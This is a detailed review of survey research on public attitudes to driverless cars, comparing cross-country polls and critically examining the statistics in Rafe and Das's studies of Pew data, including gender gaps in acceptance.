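Moody, Bailey and Zhao (2020), in *Public perceptions of autonomous vehicle safety*, analysed answers from 33,958 people in 51 countries. They looked at how safe people thought driverless cars were at the time, and how many years people expected to wait until the cars were safe enough for them to use. Their multilevel model uses personal traits such as age, sex and income to help explain differences between people in the same country, and national traits such as road death rates to help explain differences between countries. Within countries, city dwellers and people with full-time jobs, higher incomes or more education expected a shorter wait.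 People in richer countries with more cars and fewer road deaths had heard more about driverless cars but were more pessimistic about their present and future safety.

Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity, found nearly the opposite in its World Risk Poll. In 2021 the polling firm Gallup asked 125,000 people in 121 countries whether they would feel safe in a car without a human driver, and 65% said they would not. In every country, more people said they would feel unsafe than safe. The share who would feel safe was highest in Denmark, at 45%, followed by the United Arab Emirates and Afghanistan at 44%. It was lowest in Indonesia (8.4%), Zambia (11.2%) and Gabon (11.3%). Neither project asked people to compare the cars with human drivers.

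The surveys conflict most strikingly on Indonesia, which came last of 121 countries in Gallup's 2021 survey and sixth of 31 in the Ipsos survey four years later. Its Ipsos score of +38 means that at least 38% of the sample agreed they would feel safe, more than four times Gallup's figure. Opinion may have changed, but probably not by that much in four years. The samples also differed, because Gallup included people without internet access, while Ipsos interviewed Indonesians online and says they were more urban, educated or affluent than the population.

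In Gallup's worldwide results, 35% of people with post-secondary education would feel safe, compared with 25% of those with primary education or less. At every level of education, the share was at least 9 points higher among people with internet access. Together these differences come to about 20 points, while the two Indonesian results are at least 30 points apart, so who took part could explain much of the conflict but probably not all of it. Ipsos also let people answer that they neither agreed nor disagreed, and asked about a "self-driving car".

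### Why countries might differ

#### Who was in the sample

Sampling may explain some of the differences between countries in the Ipsos results. More people would feel safe than unsafe in 13 of the 31 countries, but Ipsos warns that its samples in 12 of those lean towards better-connected people. The exception is South Korea, where the score (the share who would feel safe minus the share who would feel unsafe) is +9 from about 500 people, which is barely distinguishable from zero. Scores average +26 in the 14 countries whose samples lean towards better-connected people and −21 in the 17 with representative samples.

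City living alone can't account for the gap between +26 and −21. That gap amounts to about 24 points in the share who feel safe, assuming equal numbers of neutral answers. Ipsos found that electric cars appealed to 52% of urban people and 40% of rural people. If views on driverless cars differ by a similar amount, the share who feel safe would be 12 points higher in an all-urban sample than in an all-rural one. Education, income and real differences between the countries could also contribute to the gap.

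Some national differences are real, because they also appear among the representative samples, where South Korea and France are 46 points apart. Having a younger population doesn't explain them well. Ipsos found older people less likely to feel safe, yet Japan, with one of the world's oldest populations, was much less negative than the United States.

#### Road deaths

The World Risk Poll fits poorly with the intuitive explanation for Moody and colleagues' result, which is that driverless cars have a lower standard to beat where human drivers kill more people. Zambia and Gabon have far more dangerous roads than Denmark, but their people were much less likely to say they would feel safe. The explanation doesn't work well among rich countries either. According to Ipsos, the United States has the third-highest road death rate in the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, and New Zealand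 has the fifth-highest. They scored −25 and −30 for feeling safe, while Japan, Spain and Germany, which have much safer roads, all had less negative scores.

Even where road deaths and optimism are correlated, it is hard to show that the deaths cause the optimism. Countries with few road deaths also tend to be richer and better educated. An earlier international survey, *Public opinion on automated driving*, found that people in such countries were less comfortable with their car transmitting data. The correlations between comfort and each of these national traits were all between −0.80 and −0.90, too similar to single out one trait as the explanation.

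Researchers can try to separate the effects of road deaths and income with a statistical model, but they have only one data point per country. When two traits have a correlation of r, the margin of error on each one's coefficient is 1/√(1 − r²) times what it would be if the traits were unrelated. If road deaths and income had a correlation of −0.9, the margin would be 2.3 times as wide, and 51 countries would give about as much information on each trait as ten countries in which the two were unrelated. Moody and colleagues' large number of respondents doesn't help, because everyone in a country shares the same road death rate.

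#### Exposure to robotaxis

Seeing robotaxis on the street does not seem to be enough to make people comfortable with them. Americans have had them for years and are still more negative than Italians or Poles. Among the places Ipsos lists as testing or using driverless cars, China, South Korea and Singapore scored between +9 and +39, while Belgium, Britain, Canada, France and the United States scored between −25 and −37.

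The gap between China and the West also predates the robotaxis. Schoettle and Sivak of the University of Michigan surveyed six countries in 2014, and R&D World reported that 87% of Chinese and 84% of Indian respondents had positive views of self-driving vehicles. The figure was 62% in Australia, 56% in the United States, 52% in the UK and 43% in Japan, where half were neutral. The Ipsos scores, from more than a decade later, put these countries in the same order, except that Japan has moved from last to third.

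Exposure could still matter within a country. Opinium found that 42% of people in the West Midlands, where companies have tested driverless technology, would be likely to use a driverless car after a night out, compared with 18% in the North East. Opinium suggests that local exposure may be part of the reason. But the figure was 37% in London, before any robotaxi had a licence there, and a UK poll of this size probably includes fewer than 100 people from the North East.

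#### Trust, and a readiness to agree

Trust in companies and governments roughly matches the regional pattern in views of driverless cars. Ipsos found that about half of people in Latin America and the Asia-Pacific region trusted carmakers to protect their data, against 34% in Europe and 31% in North America. In Asia, 51% trusted the government to have laws that protect data, compared with 42% in Europe and 36% in North America. These questions are about privacy, though, and people who trust a company with their data may not trust it with their safety.

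Willingness to buy a car from a technology company instead of an established carmaker matches the safety answers more closely. It was highest in China, Indonesia, Malaysia, Türkiye and Thailand, which are all among the six countries where people were most likely to feel safe in a self-driving car.

Part of this pattern may reflect how readily people in different countries agree with whatever statement a pollster gives them, since Ipsos asked about safety in agree-or-disagree form. Ipsos found that 81% of Indonesian and Chinese respondents supported dedicated cycling lanes, compared with only 54% of Germans, and it seems unlikely that Germans care so much less about cycling. This habit can't be the whole explanation, because Argentines were among the readiest to agree with statements about pedestrians and stricter traffic laws, yet they still leaned towards feeling unsafe in a self-driving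 car. National averages also can't show whether the individuals who like technology are the ones who trust the cars, which would take surveys that measure both attitudes in the same people.

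## General attitudes to AI and worry about dangerous human driving

Americans who like AI in general tend to rate its driving more highly. Americans who see a lot of dangerous driving where they live rate AI's driving about the same as everyone else does, although one might expect them to be the keenest to replace human drivers. Both findings come from an August 2024 survey in which Pew asked 5,410 people whether AI would drive better or worse than people who drive for a living. Pew also asked them about AI in general and about driving in their area, so researchers can compare each person's answers.

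In *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement*, Rafe and Das (2026) used these answers to look for what they call a push toward driverless cars, which would come from bad human driving. If the people around you tailgate and text at the wheel, a driverless car might seem better by comparison, even if you aren't fond of the technology. Most research on opinions of driverless cars looks instead for a pull, meaning something attractive about the cars, such as usefulness.

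### How Rafe and Das measured the three things

Their score for local driving concern comes from six Pew questions, each asking whether a kind of bad driving was a major problem, a minor problem or not a problem in the respondent's community. Jackson and Leppert (2024), in *Many Americans perceive a rise in dangerous driving*, reported that 78% called cellphone distraction a major problem. 63% said the same of speeding and of aggressive driving, 51% of drunk driving, 47% of driving that endangers cyclists or pedestrians, and 37% of driving under the influence of marijuana. Because so many people chose the top answer, the score doesn't distinguish well between worried and very worried people, which makes any real effect of local concern harder to detect.

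General AI attitude comes from seven questions:

- whether AI in daily life makes the person more excited or more concerned
- whether its effect on the United States over 20 years will be good or bad
- whether it will benefit or harm the person
- whether the person is comfortable with how much control they have over AI in their life
- whether they would ever trust it with important decisions
- how concerned they are about biased AI decisions
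- how concerned they are about AI impersonating people

None of these questions mentions cars. Rafe and Das combined the answers with factor analysis, which assumes that they all partly reflect one underlying attitude and gives more weight to the questions that track it best. The question about expected personal benefit or harm tracked it best, with a correlation of 0.81, and the question about concern over impersonation tracked it least well, at 0.50. Rafe and Das also used factor analysis to build the local driving score, in which the question about aggressive driving had the most weight.

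The outcome is each person's rating of AI driving, which Rafe and Das scored as 1 for "worse", 2 for "not sure", 3 for "about the same" and 4 for "better". The public's average is 2.21. Rafe and Das put "not sure" below "about the same" because they regard uncertainty as less favourable to AI than saying it equals a human. That is a reasonable guess, but it isn't based on anything Pew's respondents said.

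### The two equations

In simple form, the analysis has two equations:

general AI attitude = a × local driving concern + other factors

AI driving rating = b × general AI attitude + c × local driving concern + other factors

The other factors include age, gender, education, race, income, political ideology and region, as well as how much people had heard about AI and how often they used it. They also include people's confidence in companies to use AI responsibly and how likely they thought AI was to cause major harm. Only the first equation includes how often the person drives, which made no detectable difference.

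| Link | Coefficient | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| a: local driving concern to general AI attitude | −0.075 | −0.104 to −0.047 |
| b: general AI attitude to AI driving rating | 0.338 | 0.307 to 0.368 |
| c: local driving concern to AI driving rating | 0.037 | 0.006 to 0.068 |

One step on either score is roughly one standard deviation, a typical distance from the average. Someone one step more positive about AI than an otherwise similar person rates its driving about a third of a point higher on the four-point scale. General AI attitude has the largest standardised coefficient Rafe and Das report, more than twice the size of the next largest, for gender.

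Worry about local drivers is linked to the rating of AI driving in two ways, which nearly cancel out. In the first equation, with the other measured variables held equal, being one step more worried is associated with an attitude to AI that is 0.075 lower. Multiplying this by the coefficient for attitude in the second equation gives an indirect effect on the rating of −0.075 × 0.338 = −0.025 points. The direct effect in the second equation is +0.037 points, so overall the more worried person's rating is 0.012 points higher.

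That total, 0.012, is indistinguishable from zero. If the errors in the three coefficients are unrelated, its margin of error is about 0.033, nearly three times the estimate. Even at face value, the rise is equivalent to 4 people in every 1,000 switching from "worse" to "better".

All the factors together, including age, income, politics and general attitude to AI, leave most of the disagreement about AI driving unexplained. The first equation accounts for 7.3% of the variance in general AI attitude, and the second for 12.4% of the variance in ratings of AI driving.

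### Whether bad human driving pushes people towards AI

Rafe and Das think that worry about dangerous drivers affects attitudes to driverless cars in two opposing ways. On their account, people who feel surrounded by dangerous drivers become warier of hazards in general, including AI, and so rate AI lower. They call this risk spillover. The same people also see more reason to replace human drivers, which pushes them towards driverless cars.

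The evidence for the push is weak, however. It consists of the direct effect of 0.037, whose range almost reaches zero. Rafe and Das also reran the second equation for five other jobs in Pew's survey, for which bad driving should be irrelevant. In this version, the direct effect of local driving concern was 0.041 for driving but larger, at 0.073, for writing news stories. It was −0.029 for parole decisions and indistinguishable from zero for medical diagnosis, hiring and loans.

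Worrying about reckless drivers gives people no reason to prefer an AI journalist, so the score for local driving concern is probably measuring something broader, perhaps a low opinion of other people's competence or a readiness to give definite answers. Rafe and Das describe the result as partial support for an effect specific to driving, but they also suggest that the score reflects a broader orientation towards safety and risk. That orientation might explain the parole result, but it is a less plausible explanation for the news writing result. If the score does measure something so broad, the 0.041 for driving isn't good evidence that people are reacting to bad drivers.

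Pew's question was also poorly suited to detecting whether worry about dangerous human driving pushes people towards driverless cars, because it compared AI with people who drive for a living. Someone who worries about teenagers texting at the wheel may have no concerns about bus drivers. YouGov's comparison with "an average person" would have been a fairer test and might have shown a larger effect.

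The paper's title refers to deterioration, but the local driving score measures how serious people think the problems are, not whether they have got worse. A person whose town has always had terrible drivers therefore gets a high score. In the topline results from Pew Research Center (2024), 49% said people in their community were driving less safely than five years earlier, and 9% said more safely. Rafe and Das didn't include this question about change in their score.

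#### The "not sure" answers

The position of "not sure" on the scale could affect a result this small. If 4 in every 100 people moved from "worse" to "not sure", the average rating would rise by 0.04, slightly more than the whole direct effect, even though no more people would think that AI drives as well as a professional.

Rafe and Das's main analysis treats the four answers as equally spaced, so they also ran an ordered logistic regression, which uses only the order of the answers. Local driving concern still had a small positive coefficient and general AI attitude a large one. But this regression still depends on the order, which is doubtful, and they report no check that leaves out the "not sure" answers or puts them elsewhere on the scale.

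A related test gives some reason to doubt that "not sure" belongs between "worse" and "same" on Rafe and Das's scale. For six of nine predictors, the size of the effect differed between steps of the scale. Income, for example, might separate "worse" from "not sure" more than it separates "same" from "better". Rafe and Das reply that this is common with survey attitudes, which is true, but one would also expect it if "not sure" were in the wrong place.

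#### Traits that nobody measured

An unmeasured factor might explain why people who worry about local driving also tend to dislike AI. Rafe and Das suggest it could be general risk aversion, neuroticism or having been in a crash. An anxious person might call speeding a major problem and also expect AI to do harm, without either worry causing the other.

They report that the indirect effect would vanish if the unexplained parts of AI attitude and driving rating had a correlation of only 0.02 in size, and they advise caution for that reason. This would make the indirect effect extremely fragile, but the figure is hard to reconcile with their other results. In the standard form of this test, the correlation that cancels the indirect effect equals the correlation between AI attitude and driving rating after adjusting for everything else. Their coefficient and its standard error imply a value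 of about 0.29, so either they used an unusual version of the test or the 0.02 is a mistake.

The indirect effect is still fragile because its other half, the link between local driving concern and AI attitude, is so weak (−0.073 in standardised terms). A trait that correlated at about 0.27 with local driving concern and −0.27 with AI attitude would produce this link without any causal connection, since 0.27 × −0.27 = −0.073. Anxiety could plausibly be such a trait. Correlations of about 0.18 would be enough to produce the direct effect of local driving concern in the same way.

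A second method, the E-value, also gives a low threshold. An unmeasured trait could explain away the indirect effect if it was associated with both AI attitude and driving rating at a risk ratio of 1.16, meaning that people with the trait were roughly 16% more likely to hold the attitude and 16% more likely to give the rating. Rafe and Das reply that most of the factors they measured had weaker associations than this. This is somewhat reassuring, but those factors explain little of people's attitudes to AI, so unmeasured factors with stronger associations probably exist.

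They also matched people with above-average and below-average local driving concern who were alike on the measured factors, which left 4,524 people. The indirect effect was −0.022, close to the original estimate. Matching is a useful check on how the regression adjusts for measured traits, but it doesn't help with unmeasured ones.

#### Which came first

Everyone answered within a single week, so the survey can't show which opinion came first. To test the order, Rafe and Das swapped two variables, so that AI attitude influenced local driving concern, which then influenced the driving rating. The indirect effect shrank to −0.003, about an eighth of its former size, and they take this as support for their original order.

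The indirect effect would shrink in the reversed version whichever order is right. In that version, it is the link between the two attitudes, around −0.07, multiplied by the direct effect of local driving concern, 0.037, which gives about −0.003. In the original version, the same link is multiplied by the direct effect of AI attitude, 0.338. The comparison therefore shows only that AI attitude predicts driving ratings much better than local driving concern does.

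The link between local driving concern and AI attitude wasn't clear in every group. It was −0.095 in suburbs and −0.083 in rural areas, but −0.043 in cities, where it was not clearly different from zero. Rafe and Das suggest that city dwellers form their views of AI from more varied experience, but the difference between cities and suburbs could easily be chance. The indirect effect was also close to zero among political moderates, though not among liberals or conservatives.

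### How far to trust the link with general AI attitude

The link between general attitude to AI and ratings of AI driving is much more robust. Its coefficient was between 0.337 and 0.339 in cities, suburbs and rural areas, and using statistical estimates for missing answers barely changed it. The equations also control for whether respondents think companies will use AI responsibly and whether they think it will cause major harm. Without those controls, the coefficient would probably be larger.

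The scoring of "not sure" answers probably doesn't create this link. Four of the seven attitude questions offered that answer, and the averages Rafe and Das report match Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 152* (2025) only if they counted it as the middle of the scale. Most Americans lean negative on these four questions, so someone who answers "not sure" to everything scores above average on them for AI attitude, but slightly below average for AI driving. Such people would weaken the measured link if they affected it at all.

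Rafe and Das's analysis by gender looks wrong. When they split the sample, neither link was distinguishable from zero among men or among women, and they attribute this to the smaller samples. But in the full sample, the coefficient for AI attitude was more than 20 times its standard error. Halving the sample should reduce that ratio to about 15, which is still very strong evidence of a link, and the link was clear among just 1,302 city dwellers. Later in the paper, they also describe the link as stable across genders. An error in the gender analysis seems much more likely than a real absence of the link in both groups.

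The Pew Research Center questionnaire may have strengthened the link somewhat by putting the driving question in the middle of the questions about attitudes to AI. A person who had just said that AI would be bad for the country may have wanted to sound consistent when answering the driving question.

It is also unclear how much liking AI more would improve people's opinion of its driving. Rafe and Das argue that AI education might do more for ratings of AI driving than making local roads safer, because 0.338 is about nine times 0.037. But the survey gave respondents no AI education, and the score measures how favourable they are to AI, not how much they know about it. The influence could also run the other way, since driverless cars are among the most visible uses of AI and someone impressed by one may come to like AI more. The reversed analysis didn't test this, because it kept the driving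 rating as the final outcome.

It is not known whether the coefficient is still 0.338. Attitudes to AI have hardly changed since the survey. In August 2024, 51% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, and 11% were more excited than concerned. Pew Research Center's *Young adults concerned about AI* (2026) reports 52% and 9% for June 2026. The driverless-car questions released in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) don't repeat the comparison with human drivers.

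### Four groups by worry about AI

The people most alarmed about AI do not appear to be the most sceptical of its driving, according to a companion paper, *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026). The paper sorted 5,255 people from the same Pew survey into groups with similar answers to nine questions. Six asked how concerned people were about particular AI risks, such as misuse of personal information and job loss. The other three covered excitement, trust with important decisions, and regulation.

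They used latent class analysis, which assumes that the population contains a certain number of hidden groups, each with its own typical pattern of answers, and searches for the group sizes and patterns that best fit the data. The fit kept improving up to seven groups, the most they tried. They chose four because the improvements became smaller after that and because one group in the five-group version had only 1.5% of the sample.

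| Group | Share | Typical answer on the six AI risks | Reported score, AI against human driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Ambivalent | 10.6% | Varied, often "not too" or "not at all" concerned | 2.32 |
| Moderate Skeptics | 17.5% | Somewhat concerned | 2.64 |
| Concerned Pragmatists | 42.8% | Very concerned | 2.47 |
| Extreme Alarm | 29.1% | Extremely concerned | 2.42 |

The groups look a lot like levels of concern, from mild to severe, though Rafe and colleagues present them as different kinds of people. Some of the sorting may also reflect how people use answer scales, since some respondents tick the strongest option whatever the topic. The method assumes that people's answers to different questions are unrelated within each group, but 26 of the 36 pairs of questions violated that assumption.

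The Extreme Alarm group rated all six local driving problems as more serious than any other group did, though often only slightly. On a scale where 1 means a major problem and 3 means no problem, its average for cellphone distraction was 1.19, against 1.20 for Concerned Pragmatists and 1.45 for the AI Ambivalent. This fits the negative link Rafe and Das found between local driving concern and AI attitude, but both results come from the same survey, so one doesn't independently confirm the other. People who habitually choose the strongest option would produce the same pattern.

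#### Why the driving scores are unreliable

Rafe and colleagues say that a higher score in the last column of the table means a more favourable view of human drivers, on a scale from "AI much better" to "Humans much better". On that reading, Moderate Skeptics are, surprisingly, the most sceptical of AI driving, and the Extreme Alarm group is closer to the AI Ambivalent than to the Moderate Skeptics.

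Pew's questionnaire offered the same four answers as before, not those. Pew numbered the four for the data file, but not in order from good to bad.

| Answer | Code in Pew's questionnaire | Points from Rafe and Das |
|---|---|---|
| AI better | 1 | 4 |
| AI worse | 2 | 1 |
| About the same | 3 | 3 |
| Not sure | 4 | 2 |
| Average for the public | 2.47 | 2.21 |

The four group scores, weighted by group size, average 2.47, which is exactly the average of Pew's unaltered codes. If Rafe and colleagues had reversed the scale from the earlier paper, so that higher scores favoured human drivers, the average would have been about 2.79.

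Another question in the same paper points to the same mistake. Pew asked whether local driving had become more or less safe, offering five ordered answers and "not sure" as a sixth option. The paper's group scores average 3.82, which matches Pew's percentages if "not sure" is scored as 6, one step beyond "a lot less safely". Without the "not sure" answers, the average is 3.66.

If they used the unaltered codes, as seems almost certain, a higher score doesn't mean more scepticism. A group in which everyone said that AI drives worse would score 2.00, lower than any of the four groups, and would wrongly appear the least sceptical. If nobody in a group knew, it would score 4.00 and appear the most sceptical.

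Moderate Skeptics may simply have said "not sure" more often. About 35% of them weren't sure whether they would ever trust AI with important decisions, and a similar share weren't sure about regulation. The AI Ambivalent's low score could well mean that more of them chose "AI better", as the paper says, but it could also mean that fewer were unsure. The scores differ by more than chance would explain, so the groups probably answered the driving question differently. Finding out how would require published figures for the share of each group that gave each answer.

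Rafe and colleagues attribute their ranking to trust, arguing that Moderate Skeptics combine moderate concern with the second-highest distrust of AI, but their own figures don't support this. The probability of distrusting AI with important decisions was 46% among Moderate Skeptics, 68% among Concerned Pragmatists and 79% in the Extreme Alarm group. So the paper gives no good reason to believe that alarm about AI and doubts about its driving are separate attitudes. The earlier paper suggests that they usually go together, although its attitude score includes only two of the six AI risks that define these groups.

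### Evidence from other samples

Rafe and Das cite a 2021 meta-analysis of dozens of studies, in which Zhang and colleagues found that trust was the strongest predictor of acceptance of driverless cars, ahead of usefulness and ease of use. They also report that Hegner and colleagues (2019) and Nastjuk and colleagues (2020) found that technological optimism and trust in AI were significant predictors.

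These studies support the general pattern, but they mostly measure something different. In much of this research, "trust" means trust in the cars themselves and "acceptance" means wanting to use one, so a link between the two is unsurprising. The link between expecting to benefit from AI and rating its driving more highly is more informative because those two questions overlap less. Much of the earlier work also relied on students or online volunteers, as Rafe and Das point out, while Pew recruits its panel at random.

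Worries unrelated to crashes, such as fear of job losses, may contribute to the link. UC San Diego's *Americans Don't Just Fear Driverless Cars Will Crash* describes an analysis of answers from 4,631 members of Pew's panel, about 85% of whom expected widespread driverless cars to eliminate jobs in fields such as ride-hailing. The answers date from late 2021, according to HealthDay's *Most Americans Say They Don't Trust Driverless Cars* (2026). People who resent AI for threatening jobs may be reluctant to say that it drives well, but the analysis doesn't show whether those who worry about jobs give lower ratings for safety or skill.

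Pew's separate survey of AI experts allows a rough check on how much general attitudes to AI could explain ratings of AI driving. Of the experts, 47% were more excited than concerned about AI, compared with 11% of the public. They also rated AI driving far more highly. On the scale Rafe and Das used, their answers average 2.94, which is 0.73 points above the public's 2.21.

The experts were about one standard deviation more favourable than the public on four of the seven attitude questions: excitement, personal benefit, the effect on the country and trust in AI to make decisions. The gap was much smaller on the other three. If the experts' overall attitude was about one step more favourable, the coefficient of 0.338 would account for a little under half of the gap in driving ratings. The rest might come from their knowledge of the technology, or from the group being about three-quarters men.

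## Differences by gender, age, income and education

The AI experts Pew surveyed rated AI driving 0.73 points higher than the public did on Rafe and Das's four-point scale, and the fact that most of the experts were men explains little of that gap. Among the public, women's ratings were about 0.34 points below those of otherwise similar men. If the difference is the same among experts, a group that is three-quarters men would score about 0.08 points higher than one that is half men.

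Gender still divides Americans more consistently than age, income or education does. The most useful raw figures come from YouGov's May 2026 poll and Gallup's October 2025 poll. Gallup asked what mix of vehicles would make US roads safest, James reported in *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest*. The most popular answer was all human-operated vehicles (36%), followed by mostly human-operated (22%), an equal mix (21%), all driverless (13%) and mostly driverless (6%).

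The first column of figures below comes from Gallup and the other three from YouGov.

| Group | All-human roads safest | Average person safer to ride with now | Driverless car safer now | Driverless car safer in 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 29% | 61% | 10% | 38% |
| Women | 42% | 69% | 5% | 22% |
| Aged 18–29 | 28% | 60% | 8% | 26% |
| Aged 65 and over | 42% | 76% | 5% | 26% |
| Lower income | 48% | 64% | 6% | 22% |
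| Higher income | 22% | 65% | 14% | 44% |
| No college degree | 41% | 67% | 6% | 25% |
| College degree | 26% | 62% | 10% | 38% |

In YouGov's poll, "lower income" means a family income under $50,000 and "higher income" means $100,000 or more. Gallup's bands may differ.

These groups overlap, since graduates tend to earn more and older people are less likely to have a degree. Rafe and Das's two equations separate the factors. Like local driving concern, each factor has a direct link to the rating of AI driving and an indirect link through general attitude to AI. The indirect link is the factor's coefficient for AI attitude multiplied by 0.338.

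| Factor | Direct, per step | Through AI attitude | Total per step | Total from one end of the scale to the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being a woman | −0.257 | −0.082 | −0.339 | −0.34 (1 step) |
| Older age group | 0.017 | −0.025 | −0.008 | −0.02 (3 steps) |
| Higher income | 0.018 | 0.002 | 0.020 | 0.16 (8 steps) |
| Less education | −0.037 | −0.014 | −0.051 | −0.10 (2 steps) |
| More rural | −0.045 | −0.030 | −0.075 | −0.15 (2 steps) |
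| More liberal | 0.018 | 0.029 | 0.047 | 0.19 (4 steps) |

Rafe and Das included these factors as controls and say they do not interpret the coefficients, although they do comment on gender. The totals may also leave out some of each factor's influence, because the equations control for things the factor may affect, such as how often people use AI and the internet. If being older makes people use AI less, and using it less makes them doubt its driving, that part of the age difference won't appear in the table.

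The signs in the table depend on which way each scale runs. Pew Research Center's *Codebook and instructions for working with American Trends Panel data* (2018), a general guide to the panel, numbers education from 1 for college graduates to 3 for people with a high school education or less, and ideology from 1 for "very conservative" to 5 for "very liberal". Rafe and Das interpret their positive ideology coefficient for AI attitude to mean that liberals are more favourable, which matches Pew's numbering. They probably kept Pew's education codes too, in which case the negative coefficient means that less educated people give lower ratings. The table's entry for place of residence is based on the assumption that they numbered the categories in the order they list them: urban, suburban, rural.

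### Gender

Women are more sceptical than men in both polls and in the regression. The total gender difference of −0.34 is equivalent to moving about 11 women in every 100 from "AI better" to "AI worse". Only about a quarter of this difference comes through general attitude to AI, at least as Rafe and Das measured it, so most of the difference is not due to women liking AI less.

The polls differ in how clearly they show the gap. In YouGov's question about riding now, 10% of men and 5% of women chose the driverless car. For shares p₁ and p₂ in groups of n₁ and n₂ people, the margin of error on the difference is

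1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂).

With 523 men and 587 women, the margin of error for the gap is 3.1 points, or about 4 after multiplying by 1.34 to account for YouGov's uneven weights. The 5-point gap is therefore only slightly larger than chance could easily produce. The gap on the 50-year question is much less likely to be due to chance, at 16 points with a margin of about 7.

The gender gap almost disappeared when YouGov asked people to compare a driverless car with "a car driven by you" instead of one driven by the average person. In this version, 71% of men and 73% of women chose themselves. Support for the human driver was 10 points higher than in the standard question among men and 4 points higher among women, so part of the gap in the standard question may reflect men's lower opinion of the average driver.

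Earlier surveys found the same difference. In 2019 the motoring organisation AAA found that 79% of women and 62% of men were afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle, according to Axios' *Women are less trusting of self-driving cars* (2019). In November 2021, 17% of women and 37% of men told Pew Research Center that driverless cars were a good idea for society, while 32% of women and 25% of men were unsure.

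Dividing the gap between men and women by the standard deviation of the answers allows comparison across studies that use different scales. Rafe and Das's total is 0.30 standard deviations. *Why do people resist AI-based autonomous cars?*, a survey of 2,000 people, reports a test statistic that implies about 0.44. In *The gender gap in the acceptance of automated vehicles in Europe* (Torrao, Lehtonen and Innamaa, 2024), which covers 8,412 drivers in eight countries, the gap is about 0.14. These studies measured different things, and only Rafe and Das's figure adjusts for other factors. If answers followed a bell curve, gaps of this size would mean that a randomly chosen man was more favourable than a randomly chosen woman between 54 and 62 times in 100, so gender is a poor guide to any one person's view.

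### Why women are more sceptical

Women's greater wariness seems to be specific to driverless cars, or perhaps to unfamiliar risks, rather than a result of general nervousness in traffic. YouGov found that 81% of men and 81% of women would feel safe as a passenger in a car driven by a person, but 36% of men and 21% of women would feel safe in a driverless car. As pedestrians, 64% of men and 65% of women would feel safe in a city without driverless cars, compared with 33% of men and 22% of women in a city with them.

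#### Anxiety and perceived risk

Much of the research suggests that feelings about the cars help explain the gender difference. According to *The leading role of personality in concerns about autonomous vehicles*, Hohenberger and colleagues found that women expected less pleasure and more anxiety from automated cars than men did. The difference shrank with age. In another study, women were less willing than men to let their children ride in a driverless school bus, and emotional reactions also accounted for some of that difference.

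Torrao and colleagues review several similar findings. In Germany, Kapser and colleagues found that perceived risk strongly influenced women's acceptance but apparently not men's. Rice and Winter attributed the gender gap in the United States to fear. In Britain, Hulse and colleagues suggested that men see the cars as less risky because they are more willing to take risks in general. A Czech study found that 40% of women and 33% of men had negative feelings about connected and automated vehicles, but it was inconclusive about the cause.

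Women may be less willing to ride in driverless cars partly because they are more afraid of doing so, but this explains little without a reason for the greater fear. Differences in risk-taking would be a deeper explanation, although men and women feel equally safe with a human driver, which is some evidence against it.

#### Confidence with technology

*Acceptance of self-driving cars among the university community* (Hőgye-Nagy, Kovács and Kurucz, 2023) tested whether men accept self-driving cars more because they feel more competent with technology. The Hungarian study surveyed 1,273 people with driving licences, mostly students and staff at two universities. It measured acceptance with three questions about trying a self-driving car on a test drive, using one in ordinary traffic, and buying one if money were no object. Men averaged 5.41 on a seven-point scale and women 4.87.

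Men also rated themselves as more proficient with technology, but proficiency had no significant direct effect on acceptance, while optimism about technology did. Gender had no significant direct effect once Hőgye-Nagy and colleagues controlled for attitudes to technology and to self-driving cars. They conclude that attitudes explain the gender gap almost entirely.

That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, for the same reason as the fear explanation. Attitudes to self-driving cars and willingness to use one are nearly the same thing, so it isn't surprising that one accounts for differences in the other. The finding about proficiency is more informative, though a young, educated sample isn't ideal for testing it because few members are likely to struggle with technology.

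Pew's survey of AI experts gives a second reason to doubt that the gender gap exists simply because women know less about the technology. McClain and colleagues found larger gender gaps among the experts than among the public, whereas a difference in knowledge should have produced smaller ones. Among experts, 81% of men and 64% of women expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 31% of men and 18% of women among the public. These questions were about AI in general, however, and female AI experts may be no more familiar with driverless cars than anyone else.

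#### Control and enjoyment

Women might also be less willing to hand over control. *Shifting Perceptions and Emotional Responses to Autonomous Vehicles Using Simulated Experiences* reports a finding by Abraham and colleagues that 53% of men and 40% of women were comfortable giving an autonomous vehicle full control. People may dislike giving up control because they enjoy having it or because they expect the vehicle to crash, and this question doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

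When YouGov's question specified a "car driven by you", support for the human driver rose more among men than among women. This is some evidence against the idea that women care more than men about being in control, because if they did, support should have risen more among women. The evidence is indirect, since answers also depend on how confident people are in their own driving.

*Gauging Public Acceptance of Conditionally Automated Vehicles in the United States* (2024) found no direct effect of gender on intention to use such a vehicle. The coefficient was −0.018, with a t-statistic of 0.33, below the usual threshold of about 2 for a clear result. The model also included how useful, easy and enjoyable people expected the vehicle to be, so men's and women's average answers could still have differed. Expected enjoyment mattered more to men's intentions than to women's, which fits Hohenberger's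 emphasis on pleasure. The effects of the other four factors tested in this way did not differ clearly by gender.

#### Differences between countries

The gender gap does not appear in every country, which counts against explanations based on fixed differences between men and women. Torrao and colleagues asked drivers to rate, on a five-point scale, how far they agreed that they intended to use a "conditionally automated" (SAE Level 3) car. In Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the UK, men scored 0.30 points higher than women. In Italy, Poland, Romania and Spain, the gap was only 0.03 points, and both sexes were more willing than the men in the first four countries. An earlier study by Anania and colleagues found that Indian women were more willing than Indian men to ride in automated vehicles, while the reverse was true in the United States.

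The European gap was larger in countries with higher income per person and in countries with greater gender equality. The rank correlations were 0.93 and 0.74, where 1 means the countries fell in exactly the same order on both measures. With only eight countries, two such similar traits are almost impossible to separate. One of the paper's tables lists Poland's income per person as twice Italy's, but the correlation of 0.93 matches the correct order, so the error seems confined to the table.

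Risk-taking could still explain the gap between men's and women's attitudes to automated cars, even though the gap is larger in more equal countries. Torrao and colleagues cite a survey of 80,000 people in 76 countries by Falk and Hermle, who found that men and women differ more in their willingness to take risks, among other preferences, in richer and more equal countries. The gap in attitudes to automated cars could be part of that pattern.

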